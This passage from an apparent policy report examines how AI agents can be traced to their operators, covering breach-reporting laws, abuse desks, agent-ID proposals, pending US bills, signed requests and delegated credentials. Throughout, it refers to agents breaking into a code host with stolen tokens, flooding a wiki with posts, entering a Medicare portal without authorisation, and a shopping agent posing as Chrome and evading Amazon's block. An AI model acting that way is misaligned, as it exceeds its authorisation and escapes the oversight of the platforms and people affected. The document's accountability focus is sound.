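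- It may send both to NCMEC in connection with a child-abuse report.

Somewhat oddly, if GitHub suspected that an agent was misusing Dana's token, the Act would let it send the log entries to AWS or a model vendor, but not to the FBI unless an exception applied. An exception would often apply if the company were itself the victim, because reporting a break-in protects its property. Platforms can disclose public posts more easily, because the California Supreme Court held in 2018 that a user who makes a post public has consented to its disclosure.

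The Act is less of an obstacle than it may seem for platforms that want to help trace an agent. The details that Hugging Face and OpenAI compared to find the source of the July attack were mostly records, not messages. Platforms still need a legal basis under the GDPR to share European users' data, and they may have promised users more privacy in their own policies than the Act requires. The Act also only permits disclosure, so a platform can decline to share anything until a court or an investigator with the required paperwork compels it.

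### Abuse desks

Most complaints about misbehaving software are made outside these laws, to an abuse desk, the team at a hosting company, network or platform that handles complaints about its own customers. This convention is older than most of these laws. RFC 2142, an internet standard from 1997, reserves the mailbox name "abuse" at every domain for complaints about bad behaviour. RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, requires networks to publish an abuse contact and checks each year that the mailbox works. Big platforms, including GitHub and AWS, also accept complaints through web forms.

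Suppose the moderator of DseWiki, the programmers' wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with posts, had wanted to complain in June. The moderator would have copied the IP addresses and times of a few edits, looked up the addresses' network in a public registry, and emailed the evidence to the network's abuse contact. The network's staff would have checked which customer was using those addresses at the time. They could then have forwarded the complaint, warned the customer or suspended the account, probably without telling the moderator who the customer was.

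This route has two advantages over the laws in the table. It requires no minimum level of harm, so a nuisance is enough. The complaint can also reach the operator through a company that knows who the operator is, even though the victim does not. If the edits came from addresses that led to OpenAI or one of its suppliers, a forwarded email might have alerted OpenAI in early June. But the agents could have used shared addresses that hid the customer, and the moderator had no particular reason to write, having taken the posts for ordinary spam.

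Existing law supports abuse reporting only in some cases. Article 16 of the DSA requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content, but only content that the host stores. It is poorly suited to complaints that a rented server is attacking other people's computers. The NIS2 logging regulation requires providers to give their employees, suppliers and customers a simple way to report suspicious events, but the owner of a wiki flooded by agents usually has no such relationship with the company whose servers the agents used.

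### Two events, run through every regime

In the first test, an agent breaks into a code host that employs several hundred people and has users in Europe and the United States. It copies the access tokens of 2,000 named users. In the second test, an agent adds 13,000 unwanted posts in a week to a hobby wiki that anyone can edit, without breaking into anything.

| Law or channel | Stolen tokens at the code host | Unwanted posts on the wiki |
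|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A | No duty | No duty, unless the wiki is a covered provider and knows of child abuse material in the posts |
| DSA Article 16 | No duty, unless someone reports illegal content, such as tokens published on the host's own site | Only if the DSA covers the wiki and someone reports illegal content |
| DSA Article 18 | No duty, unless someone's life or safety is at risk | No duty |
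| GDPR Articles 33 and 34 | Authority told, unless risk is unlikely; users told if the risk is high | No duty |
| NIS2 Article 23 | Response team or regulator told, if the host is a covered company | No duty |
| CIRCIA | Possibly CISA, once the rule is in force | No duty |
| Stored Communications Act | May share records with other companies | May share records with other companies, if the Act applies |
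| Abuse desk | Optional | Optional |

Suppose the host's staff see an alert at 9 a.m. on a Monday and are reasonably certain of the theft by 3 p.m. The host must send the NIS2 early warning by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and both the fuller NIS2 notification and the GDPR notice by 3 p.m. on Thursday. CIRCIA would set a similar limit to the Thursday one if it covered the company. The host would also have to tell the 2,000 users without undue delay if the theft put them at high risk, which is likely if the tokens open private code. It might not have to tell them if it cancelled every token before the agent could use it, because under the GDPR a controller need not notify users once its later measures have removed the high risk.

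In the United States, state breach laws add duties, but they may not cover this theft. California's law, for instance, applies to a username or email address taken together with the password or security answer that opens the account. An access token is neither a password nor a security answer, so a lawyer might argue that the law does not apply.

The view holds up well on this point. Hugging Face kept to a similar timetable in July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. A rule requiring the company to identify the agent before reporting would only have delayed the report.

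In the wiki case, by contrast, the agent used the edit button as any visitor could, so there was no breach of security and the GDPR does not apply. The owner is too small for NIS2 and runs nothing like critical infrastructure. The DSA applies to services that people normally provide for payment, so it may not cover the site. Even if it does, junk links are usually legal.

Size explains only part of this. NIS2 would cover a large European social network, but the same 13,000 posts there would count as a significant incident only if they caused serious disruption or loss or compromised the network's data. A network of that size would routinely remove them.

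### Answers to the gaps

Defenders of existing law can reply that the empty column is deliberate. Legislators set thresholds so that regulators would not receive a report about every wave of spam, and a wiki owner who can delete the posts in an afternoon has suffered little harm. This seems right when judged by the damage to DseWiki.

But those posts mattered because they were one sign of unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents across many small sites, not because of the damage to the wiki. A law that measures harm to each victim will miss a warning sign that is spread thinly across many of them. The EU's logging regulation counts small incidents as one significant incident only if they occur at a single company, share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and together exceed the financial threshold. No law in the table would have linked the posts on DseWiki to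 the activity on the other sites.

A second reply is that governments can easily adjust the existing channels. NIS2 lets organisations voluntarily report threats and near misses, including organisations the directive doesn't otherwise cover. In November 2026 CISA revised its incident form to ask whether an event involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and it could add a similar question about AI agents. This would help a victim who already suspects an agent, but DseWiki's moderator didn't suspect one.

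The harder gap is that all the breach laws in the table place the duty on the organisation that suffered the incident, which may not be the one that knows about it. In the Medicare case, that organisation was the last to find out. If NIS2 had applied to Services Australia, the 24-hour deadline would have run only from when its security team confirmed the vulnerability, so it would have met the deadline easily, nearly three months after the agent got in. OpenAI had known of the access for weeks by then, but a law of this kind would not have required it to report, because the incident had happened on somebody else's system.

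Defenders of this view can answer that the EU AI Act and recent US state laws already give developers some reporting duties. They may be right, but by giving this answer they concede that a duty on the platform could not have produced the missing report.

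## The view that agents should identify themselves

When OpenAI's agents filled DseWiki with links, the moderator could not tell whom to contact. Unlike a reporting deadline, an identifier in each edit request might have helped, if it had led to someone who could stop the agents.

### What an ID would contain

The case for this view rests largely on two 2024 papers with the same lead author, Alan Chan. One of them, *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposes three measures: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause them. This doesn't require anyone to store the data, but it catches only problems that software can recognise at once. Logs help with problems that nobody recognised at the time. Some would have to be kept long after the agent stops running, because its effects may appear later. Identifiers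 make both monitoring and logs more useful. A platform could see that forty unusual requests came from one agent, or find that agent's entries in a log months later.

The second paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), works out the identifier in detail. Each ID would belong to an instance, which is roughly one continuous session between a user and an AI system. If Dana, the programmer at the online shop, opened two sessions with the same coding agent, each would have its own ID. An ID consists of a unique string and some attributes, meaning information attached to the string or linked from it. For a first version, the paper suggests these attributes:

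- the system's published documentation
- a database of past incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any instance that created this one, and of any that it created.

The last item would help with sub-agents. If one of Dana's five sub-agents started a server and then finished, AWS could follow the links back to the session she had opened, provided AWS had recorded the ID.

The list does not include Dana's name. The paper would have a user's identity disclosed only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure, and suggests that perhaps only government authorities should see it. In an ordinary case, GitHub would learn which vendor to contact, and the vendor could look up the customer.

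### Who would issue and check it

The vendor would normally issue the ID, because it can see when a user opens a new session. A platform receiving the ID would have to guard against three kinds of fraud. Ordinary web encryption prevents somebody from altering the ID on its way to the platform, and a digital signature prevents somebody from forging an ID and attributing it to a vendor. Preventing somebody from copying a genuine ID onto a different agent requires binding the ID to the particular request, and technical standards would have to specify how. Without these protections, an attacker's agent could pose as somebody else's, and an innocent user would be blamed.

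Dana's agent also presents a practical difficulty, because it pushes code from her laptop. The vendor could supply an ID with its replies, but the software on the laptop would have to attach it, and GitHub would need a place to record it. For operators with no vendor, the paper suggests a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections.

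### Why anyone would present one

Platforms have an interest in IDs, which they could use to turn away untrustworthy agents and investigate abuse. Persuading the agent's side to cooperate is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that platforms could slow down agents that present no ID, or let agents with one skip the CAPTCHA puzzles that keep bots out. They point to HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, as a precedent. No central authority forced websites to adopt it, but it became normal after browsers began warning people about sites without it.

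They would use IDs mainly for services through which an agent can do a lot at once, such as those for making large payments or contacting people, because IDs cost money to implement and create privacy risks. They recommend limited experiments and say that agents without IDs should still have access. The earlier paper applies the same principle to logs, suggesting that a regulator might want every action recorded in a high-risk setting and only summaries elsewhere.

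A bank can easily scale the identification requirement to the stakes because it can see the size of a transfer before it goes through. This is harder for a code host such as GitHub, which usually can't tell in advance whether a push will correct a spelling mistake or expose a shop's card numbers. GitHub could instead set the requirement by type of action, for example by asking for an ID before an agent deletes a repository or changes who has access to it.

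### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that finding a responsible person will not be enough. They use "thin identity" for tying each action by an AI to a human it acted for, and "thick identity" for sorting AIs into separate, lasting agents, each with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent itself.

Arbel and colleagues give the example of a household in 2030 that lets an assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody acknowledges the agent that approved the connection. Thin identity would establish whose agent it was, but that person may have taken every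 reasonable care, and penalising them would then prevent very little. Arbel and colleagues compare the case to a murder committed by a shop employee. If the law could punish only the employer, it would miss the person best placed to prevent the crime.

Arbel and colleagues' remedy is the "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a digital certificate and could grant other AIs limited authority under it. An act without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's. The registered owners supply the thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through incentives. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with AIs whose goals matched theirs. Badly run A-corps would go out of business.

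Arbel and colleagues do not think people would adopt this voluntarily. Anyone who makes or uses an agent risks liability for what it does, so other things being equal they would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Hiding is also easy, because starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company. Arbel and colleagues therefore turn to legal mandates, which governments could enforce by controlling access to American markets and to computing power.

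This reasoning weakens the comparison with HTTPS. Website owners adopted HTTPS because they wanted visitors to trust them. An operator whose agent can already log in with a person's token gains little from identifying it as an agent and may be sued for doing so.

The thin kind of identification is the one that matters to a platform. GitHub needs to know whom to call and which agent to block, and it can do both without deciding whether five sub-agents are one actor or five. The certificate would help only with acts that need legal recognition. A court could treat a contract without one as void, but an agent with a stolen password can get into a server whether or not the law recognizes the login.

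### Two bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make registration a condition of access to the largest platforms. The discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), covers agents that a user has expressly authorised to shop, post or change settings on a consumer platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Anyone offering such an agent, or running one only for themselves, would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC or an independent certification body would evaluate the registration. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the purpose is to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, as the Cambridge Analytica quiz app did on Facebook.

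A registered agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and avoid foreseeable harm to the user. It could not pass its authority to another company's AI without specific permission, and it would have to keep real-time records of its actions.

The platform would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair terms. It could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards and refuse agents that failed them, but it would then have to send the FTC a report explaining the refusal, give the provider a chance to fix the problem (14 days in the draft), and report any suspected violation of the standards. The FTC would publish the reports without personal or commercially sensitive details. None of the existing laws requires platforms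 to report on agents in this way.

The draft's June text directs the FTC to make rules ensuring that a request on a user's behalf is "verifiable", and asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration. A platform would learn that a registered provider's agent was acting for one of its own account holders, whom it already knew. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* said that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the June text has no such clause.

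The user could get the agent's records on request and have them deleted. The draft gives neither the platform nor anyone the agent harms a right to see them. If Dana's agent had damaged a stranger's repository, Dana could lawfully have told the agent to delete its records of the damage, unless another law required her to keep them.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, described it that month as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The firm notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its instructions. It also does not address an agent that operates the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. The June draft would not have covered OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, on DseWiki or in the Medicare portal,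 because no user of those services had authorised them.

The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, a House bill, takes a simpler approach without a registry. It would forbid anyone to deploy or direct a "stealth bot" to access a website or digital platform. The office of Rep. Laurel Lee, its sponsor, says that web crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) would have to identify themselves accurately and disclose their purpose. Bots could not pose as human users in connection with generative AI services, and the FTC could seek civil penalties. These duties would fall on whoever runs the bot. Websites would have better information for their logs, but they would probably get the name of a company and not of the customer whose question prompted the visit.

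Judging by its supporters, the bill was prompted by AI companies copying online content. The office of Rep. Gus Bilirakis, a co-sponsor, lists mainly news publishers, along with Reddit, and they complain that AI companies copy their work. The prohibition might also cover an agent that pretended to be human while editing a wiki, since editing involves accessing a website, but the supporters' complaint is not about unauthorised edits.

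Lee introduced the bill as H.R. 9915 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to TollBit (2026), a company that sells bot-management tools to websites, New York's legislature has passed a similar bill that covers only news publishers' sites, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August. Both federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

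### Identification by contract

A platform can also require identification in its own terms. GitHub's terms of service have long required a human to set up any account used for automated tasks, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. Amazon's agreement with its sellers, as amended in March 2026, requires AI agents to identify themselves as automated and to stop if Amazon asks.

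Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in a federal court in California in November 2025 over an agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet's agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that after Amazon blocked it in August, Perplexity released an update within a day to get around the block. Amazon argued that this was unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permissions and does not need to identify itself separately. It also accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing shoppers advertisements.

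In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals temporarily suspended the order later that month.

If Chesney's reasoning is upheld, a platform could use anti-hacking law against an agent that enters users' accounts after the platform has refused it access. This would help a great deal against a company with a public product and a known address, but it would have done little for Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, who did not know whom to sue.

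The case also shows that a platform may want agents labelled for commercial reasons. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and a rule that makes rival agents visible also makes them easy to exclude. To prevent this, Warner's draft would require a platform that runs its own agent to offer competitors an equivalent interface. On that view, an agent that identifies itself should get access in return.

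### What a platform could do with the information

Suppose Dana's agent misreads an instruction and starts deleting files from the shop's repository. GitHub already knows which account and token the agent is using, so it can cancel the token, suspend the account or email Dana. Cancelling the token would stop the agent even if GitHub did not know it was an agent.

If GitHub knew that an agent was responsible, it could block the agent and let Dana keep working. It could also set separate rules for agents in advance, such as asking her to confirm any deletion an agent requests. Amazon wanted something similar, since it had no complaint against the customers whose accounts Comet was using. When a person and an agent share a credential, a platform cannot tell them apart by the account alone. Dana could get much of the same benefit without a new law by giving her agent a separate token with fewer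 permissions.

A label also helps a community enforce rules about who may take part. It let Shambaugh reject the agent's proposal to matplotlib, though he could not identify the operator from it.

Chan and colleagues make a stronger argument about agents that move between platforms. Cancelling an agent's token keeps it off only one service. If several services reported the same ID to the same vendor, the vendor could recognise one malfunctioning agent and shut it down. Accounts do not allow this, because a user's GitHub username doesn't identify them to AWS. But Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs might only save time in their example of an agent that places scam calls, since police could trace the caller through internet providers' records anyway.

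In the 2026 cases, people often lacked time. The table assumes that each agent had presented a genuine ID, which is doubtful for agents that were breaking rules.

| Case | What the account showed | Value of knowing it was an agent | Value of an ID leading to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The agents held 14 users' credentials, so account names could mislead | Little, because staff had worked it out | OpenAI's name about a week sooner |
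| DseWiki | Little, because anyone could edit | A reason to doubt that the posts were ordinary spam | Somebody to contact on 2 June |
| Medicare portal | Nothing, because the agent used no private account | Perhaps an earlier look at the requests | A contact in June instead of September, if anyone had looked |
| matplotlib | An account openly run by an agent | Grounds for closing the proposal | A vendor that might have known the customer |

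The answer therefore depends on what the platform learns. Knowing only that the actor is an agent is mainly useful before it acts, for deciding what to allow. After something has gone wrong, the platform needs a way to reach the operator. An ID helps most when there is no account or the account belongs to somebody else, and much less when the account holder is genuine and answers email, as Dana would.

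This also means that a platform cannot safely assume an unlabeled action was taken by a person. An agent that uses Dana's token and presents no ID looks just like Dana, so stricter rules for agents would bind only those whose software identifies them as agents. GitHub could address this by requiring everyone to prove they are human, but that would burden Dana as well as her agent.

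## How a request can prove which agent sent it

Suppose that Dana asks a shopping assistant whether a supplier has blue mugs in stock. Unlike her coding agent, this one runs in a browser on its vendor's servers. Its request to the supplier's website begins roughly like this:

```
GET /stock/blue-mugs HTTP/1.1
Host: mugs.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh) Chrome/142.0
```

The last line is the user-agent string, which is supposed to describe the software making the request. The sender can write anything in it, so a scraper can call itself Google's crawler and an agent can call itself Chrome. The reason may be innocent. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent driving a real browser may identify itself as one so that pages display properly. Willison found ChatGPT's agent doing this when he looked at its headers, the labelled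 lines that accompany a request.

Even an accurate user-agent string may not identify a person. In *A Scanner Named ARWP*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) traced 56 requests sent under the name "arwp-scanner/0.1" to an open-source tool with that exact string in its code. The requests came from eight Microsoft network addresses that matched the published list for GitHub Actions, a service that runs customers' jobs on shared machines. This identified the tool and the hosting service but not who had started the job, which GitHub presumably has on record. If the tool had used Chrome's name instead, hrbrmstr would have had only the addresses.

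### Signing the request

A digital signature replaces the free text with something that a stranger can't copy. The general method, HTTP Message Signatures, has been a published internet standard since February 2024. Web Bot Auth is a narrower set of rules for bots and agents that builds on it. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet standards, is still drafting those rules. In Dana's example they would work as follows:

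1. The assistant's vendor creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot make one.
2. The vendor publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own website, agent.example.
3. Before sending the request, the vendor's software lists the parts it wants to protect, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and signs the result with the private key.
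4. The supplier's server fetches the directory and picks out the right key. It rebuilds the same list from the request that arrived and checks the signature against it. If someone has altered a protected part, the check fails.

The server can store the public key and reuse it for later requests. A security company that handles the site's traffic can also check requests for the site.

The signed request has three extra headers, shown here in simplified form:

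| Header | Example contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | agent.example | Shows where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input | Covers the site, method, path and Signature-Agent header; created 14:10:00, expires 14:11:00; key fingerprint; tag "web-bot-auth" | Lists what the vendor signed, with which key, and for how long the signature is valid |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The signature itself |

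Web Bot Auth requires the signature to cover the name of the site and the Signature-Agent header, but not the page, the method or the contents. If the vendor signed only the minimum, anyone who got hold of the request, such as an intermediary passing it along, could attach the same headers to an order for 500 mugs, and the supplier's log would show the vendor as the sender. Signing the method and path prevents this. To protect the contents of an order or a wiki edit, the sender must also add a fingerprint of the contents and sign that. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, so a platform that wants evidence of who wrote an edit would need to ask for the signed fingerprint.

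Short expiry times also limit how long a copied signature can be reused. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, while Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. The ChatGPT signature that Willison captured was valid for an hour and covered the request's method and path.

### What a valid signature proves

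A valid signature proves that somebody holding the private key for agent.example signed the protected parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

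The supplier in the example learns the vendor's name but not Dana's. This is deliberate, since Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person. If the assistant misbehaved, the supplier could tell the vendor when it happened and on which page, whereas DseWiki's moderator had no such contact.

A signature identifies even less when many customers share a key. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with its own key. Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Until then, a site can tell that a request came through AgentCore but not whose agent made it, and blocking the key would block every customer.

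Cloudflare offers a partial answer, the Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking the others. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports Cloudflare's reasoning that a remotely hosted agent stands between the user and the site, much like a VPN, so the site cannot see the user directly. Sites used to be able to block such intermediaries, but Cloudflare expects that to stop working once most traffic comes from agents. Its post gives no date for this and no figure for current agent traffic. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the tools it recommends.

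A stolen key can still work after the vendor removes it from its directory, because the vendor has no way to notify sites that have already stored a copy. Those sites keep accepting the key until they fetch the directory again. The sample directory in Meunier and Major's draft permits storage for 24 hours, so a thief might be able to sign as the vendor for a day.

Vendors are supposed to replace their signing keys regularly and delete the old ones, so a site that wants to recheck a signature months later must have kept the signature, the public key and the parts of the request that the signature covered. A log entry that reads only "verified: agent.example" records the site's conclusion but doesn't let investigators or anyone else test it.

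### Drafts and early adopters

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and Meunier, who works there, wrote the first draft. The IETF approved a working group that October. At a meeting in November, several engineers objected that the group should first define the problem it wanted to solve, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a less demanding approach, in which both sides present certificates when they connect. Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could host someone else's public key on their own website.

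The current text deals with much of Hoyland's point. An impostor who copied the vendor's public key to impostor.example still couldn't sign requests, because signing requires the private key. The impostor also couldn't relabel one of the vendor's genuine requests, because the signature covers the header that names agent.example. Servers must also store each key with the address where they found it.

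The group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text. The draft is not yet a standard and will expire in March 2027 unless someone updates it. The group is behind schedule. Its charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 as the date for sending the technical specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval.

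Companies have started using the protocol anyway:

- OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.
- Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings as well.
- Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Few of Muse's requests carried a signature by the end of that month.
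- Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many large sites, check signatures before requests reach their customers. Akamai's customers can then allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot.
- AWS (2025) checks signatures in its web firewall, but only for sites that use its CloudFront delivery service. It lets verified agents through by default.

Amazon's default is convenient, but it treats a known identity as a reason for access, and a signature alone does not justify access. If OpenAI had signed every edit its agents made to DseWiki, the edits would have been just as unwelcome.

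The charter also leaves out HTTP APIs, which account for a large part of what agents do, and covers only websites intended for people. Web Bot Auth therefore does not apply when Dana's coding agent starts a server through the AWS API. A separate IETF group is working on traffic between programs. Its proposal, by Salowey and Sheffer, describes how a running program could present a token that establishes its identity and sign each request with a matching private key. This proposal is also a draft, and it is designed for services that already have a way to issue and recognise such tokens.

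### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

A signature from agent.example does not show whether Dana allowed the agent to use her account. Delegated credentials are meant to show this. They are usually based on OAuth, the standard that lets a user allow an app to read a calendar without giving it a password. An OAuth extension called token exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, allows one token to identify two parties, such as Dana and the agent.

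Suppose the shop's code host supported this for Dana's coding agent. The agent's software would send an authorisation server two tokens, one representing Dana and one representing the agent, and ask for permission to change a single repository. If the server's rules allowed it, the server would return a new token with contents like these:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | dana | The user whose authority the agent is using |
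| act (actor) | coding-agent-7 | The agent using it |
| aud (audience) | code-host.example | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | write to checkout | What the agent may do |
| exp (expiry) | 14:30 | When the token stops working |

The code host could then log that coding-agent-7 pushed the code for Dana. A push by Dana herself would have no actor field. If the agent tried to delete a different repository, the host would refuse, because the scope covers only one.

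The extension does not guarantee this, because it also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Dana and the code host cannot tell that an agent is using it. The operator and the authorisation server determine which kind of token is issued, so a platform that wants to identify the agent has to require the actor field.

If coding-agent-7 hands the testing to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can exchange the token for a new one. The new token names the sub-agent as the current actor, records coding-agent-7 inside that field as the previous actor, and keeps Dana as the subject. An investigator could read the whole chain of delegation from one log entry. Under RFC 8693, however, a service must not use the earlier actors to decide whether to allow a request. The server should give the sub-agent fewer permissions than coding-agent-7 had, but the standard leaves that to local policy.

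Agents can skip the exchange. Most OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, so coding-agent-7 could pass its own token to the sub-agent, and the log would show only coding-agent-7. Tying the token to a private key makes a stolen copy useless without the key, but an agent willing to share its token can share the key too.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South et al., 2025) proposes a fuller version for AI agents that uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent and describes its properties, and the third links the two and sets out what the agent may do. The paper also suggests turning a user's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that the user can review. For example, Dana might write "fix the checkout page but don't touch customer data", and software would convert that into a list of permitted files and actions.

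Later that year, South and another group of colleagues examined the practical difficulties in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. They found that existing methods work reasonably well when one organisation controls the users, agents and services. Managing identity gets harder when agents work across organisations or create other agents, because each service has to decide whose tokens to trust. Users may also get so many permission requests that they approve them without reading them.

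A delegated credential would show which actions in Dana's AWS log from 1 December were hers and which were her agent's. It would also stop a thief who had copied only an expired token. But the log still would not show whether the agent had followed her orders, acted unprompted or been misled by a web page, because the token records only what the agent was allowed to do.

### What code hosts and clouds offer today

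GitHub supports two kinds of separate identity for software: an ordinary account that a person sets up for a machine, and a registered app. An app can act under its own name with a token that lasts one hour, or for a user with a token that lasts eight hours by default. Dana could use either kind of identity to separate her agent's pushes from her own, but GitHub does not require her to.

Many coding agents add a commit trailer, a line at the end of the message that accompanies a saved change, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". Anthropic's Claude Code does this by default. Trailers help colleagues reviewing the code, but they are weak evidence because anyone can type one, delete one or turn the feature off. The author's name on a commit is no better, because Git accepts whatever name and email address the user has configured. GitHub's record of the credential used to push the commit is more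 reliable, for as long as GitHub keeps it.

The big cloud providers have begun to offer identities designed for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own entry in a company's directory, where the company can name a human sponsor responsible for the agent. Amazon's AgentCore can combine an agent's identity with the user's when the agent needs access to another service. Google can assign an identity to each agent on its managed agent service, and its audit logs can show both identities when one account uses another's permissions. AWS has a comparable feature, called source identity, that keeps the original user's name attached as software moves from one temporary role to another. When it is switched on, an investigator can identify the original user without tracing back through each role.

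The providers' documentation gives these defaults for logging:

| Service | Logged by default | Kept by default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Administrative events for organisations; Git events for enterprise customers | 180 days; 7 days for Git events |
| AWS | Management actions, such as starting a server | 90 days |
| Microsoft Azure | Changes to cloud resources | 90 days |
| Microsoft Entra | Sign-ins and directory changes | 7 days on the free plan, 30 on paid plans |
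| Google Cloud | Administrative changes | 400 days |

By default, the three clouds generally don't log reads of individual stored files. If an agent with valid credentials copied a shop's customer records from cloud storage, the log might not show it unless the shop had already turned on more detailed logging, which can cost extra. An agent ID would not help without a log entry to attach it to.

All these identities also exist only if the operator chooses to set them up. A company can require them for its own staff and systems, but AWS would still accept Dana's ordinary access key from her agent.

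### NIST's project and a registry built on hardware

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working mainly on the company's side of the problem. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a project in a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked companies and agencies how to identify and control agents that use enterprise systems with little supervision, and proposed adapting existing identity tools, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a November talk on NIST's next steps. The draft imposes no duties on anyone. Because it focuses on enterprise systems, it would help a bank with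 thousands of its own agents more than a wiki visited by a stranger's agents.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a way to identify agents run by strangers. It is an individual's proposal that the IETF has not adopted, and the April 2026 version expired on 31 October. Drake would tie each agent's identity to a security chip, smart card or similar component containing a key that nobody can extract. Anyone who wanted a thousand top-tier identities would have to buy a thousand devices, whereas a thousand ordinary key pairs can be created in moments. Agents without such hardware could still register at a lower level of trust.

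Drake models the registry on the system for internet domain names. A central authority would set policy, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would check the hardware and issue tokens that websites can verify with existing login software. Identities and their reputations would be permanent, but the registry could cancel an identity's link to a lost or compromised device.

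The cost argument is weaker for virtual security chips, which cloud providers create in software and Drake also accepts. The scheme also works poorly for sub-agents. If five of them run on Dana's laptop, they share one chip, so they cannot each have a hardware-backed identity.

Drake writes that human operators are "accommodated but not required", which is a more serious problem for attribution. A platform could therefore recognise a device whenever it returned, and refuse it, without learning who owned it. The platform could find the owner only if someone had checked a person's or company's identity when the device was registered or the server was rented.

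## The view that platforms should know their customers

An agent identifier works only if the operator's software presents it, whereas know-your-customer (KYC) rules do not depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent has to run on some computer, it usually calls a model through an account with a vendor, and somebody has to pay for both. If the companies selling these services have verified their customers, an investigator can trace an account to a person or company, however the agent describes itself.

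Suppose a stranger's agent attacks the website of Dana's shop from a rented server. The IP address in the shop's log identifies the hosting company, which can look up the customer. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would improve only that lookup, by making the customer record more likely to contain a real name. Without the rule, the record may hold little more than an email address and a card number.

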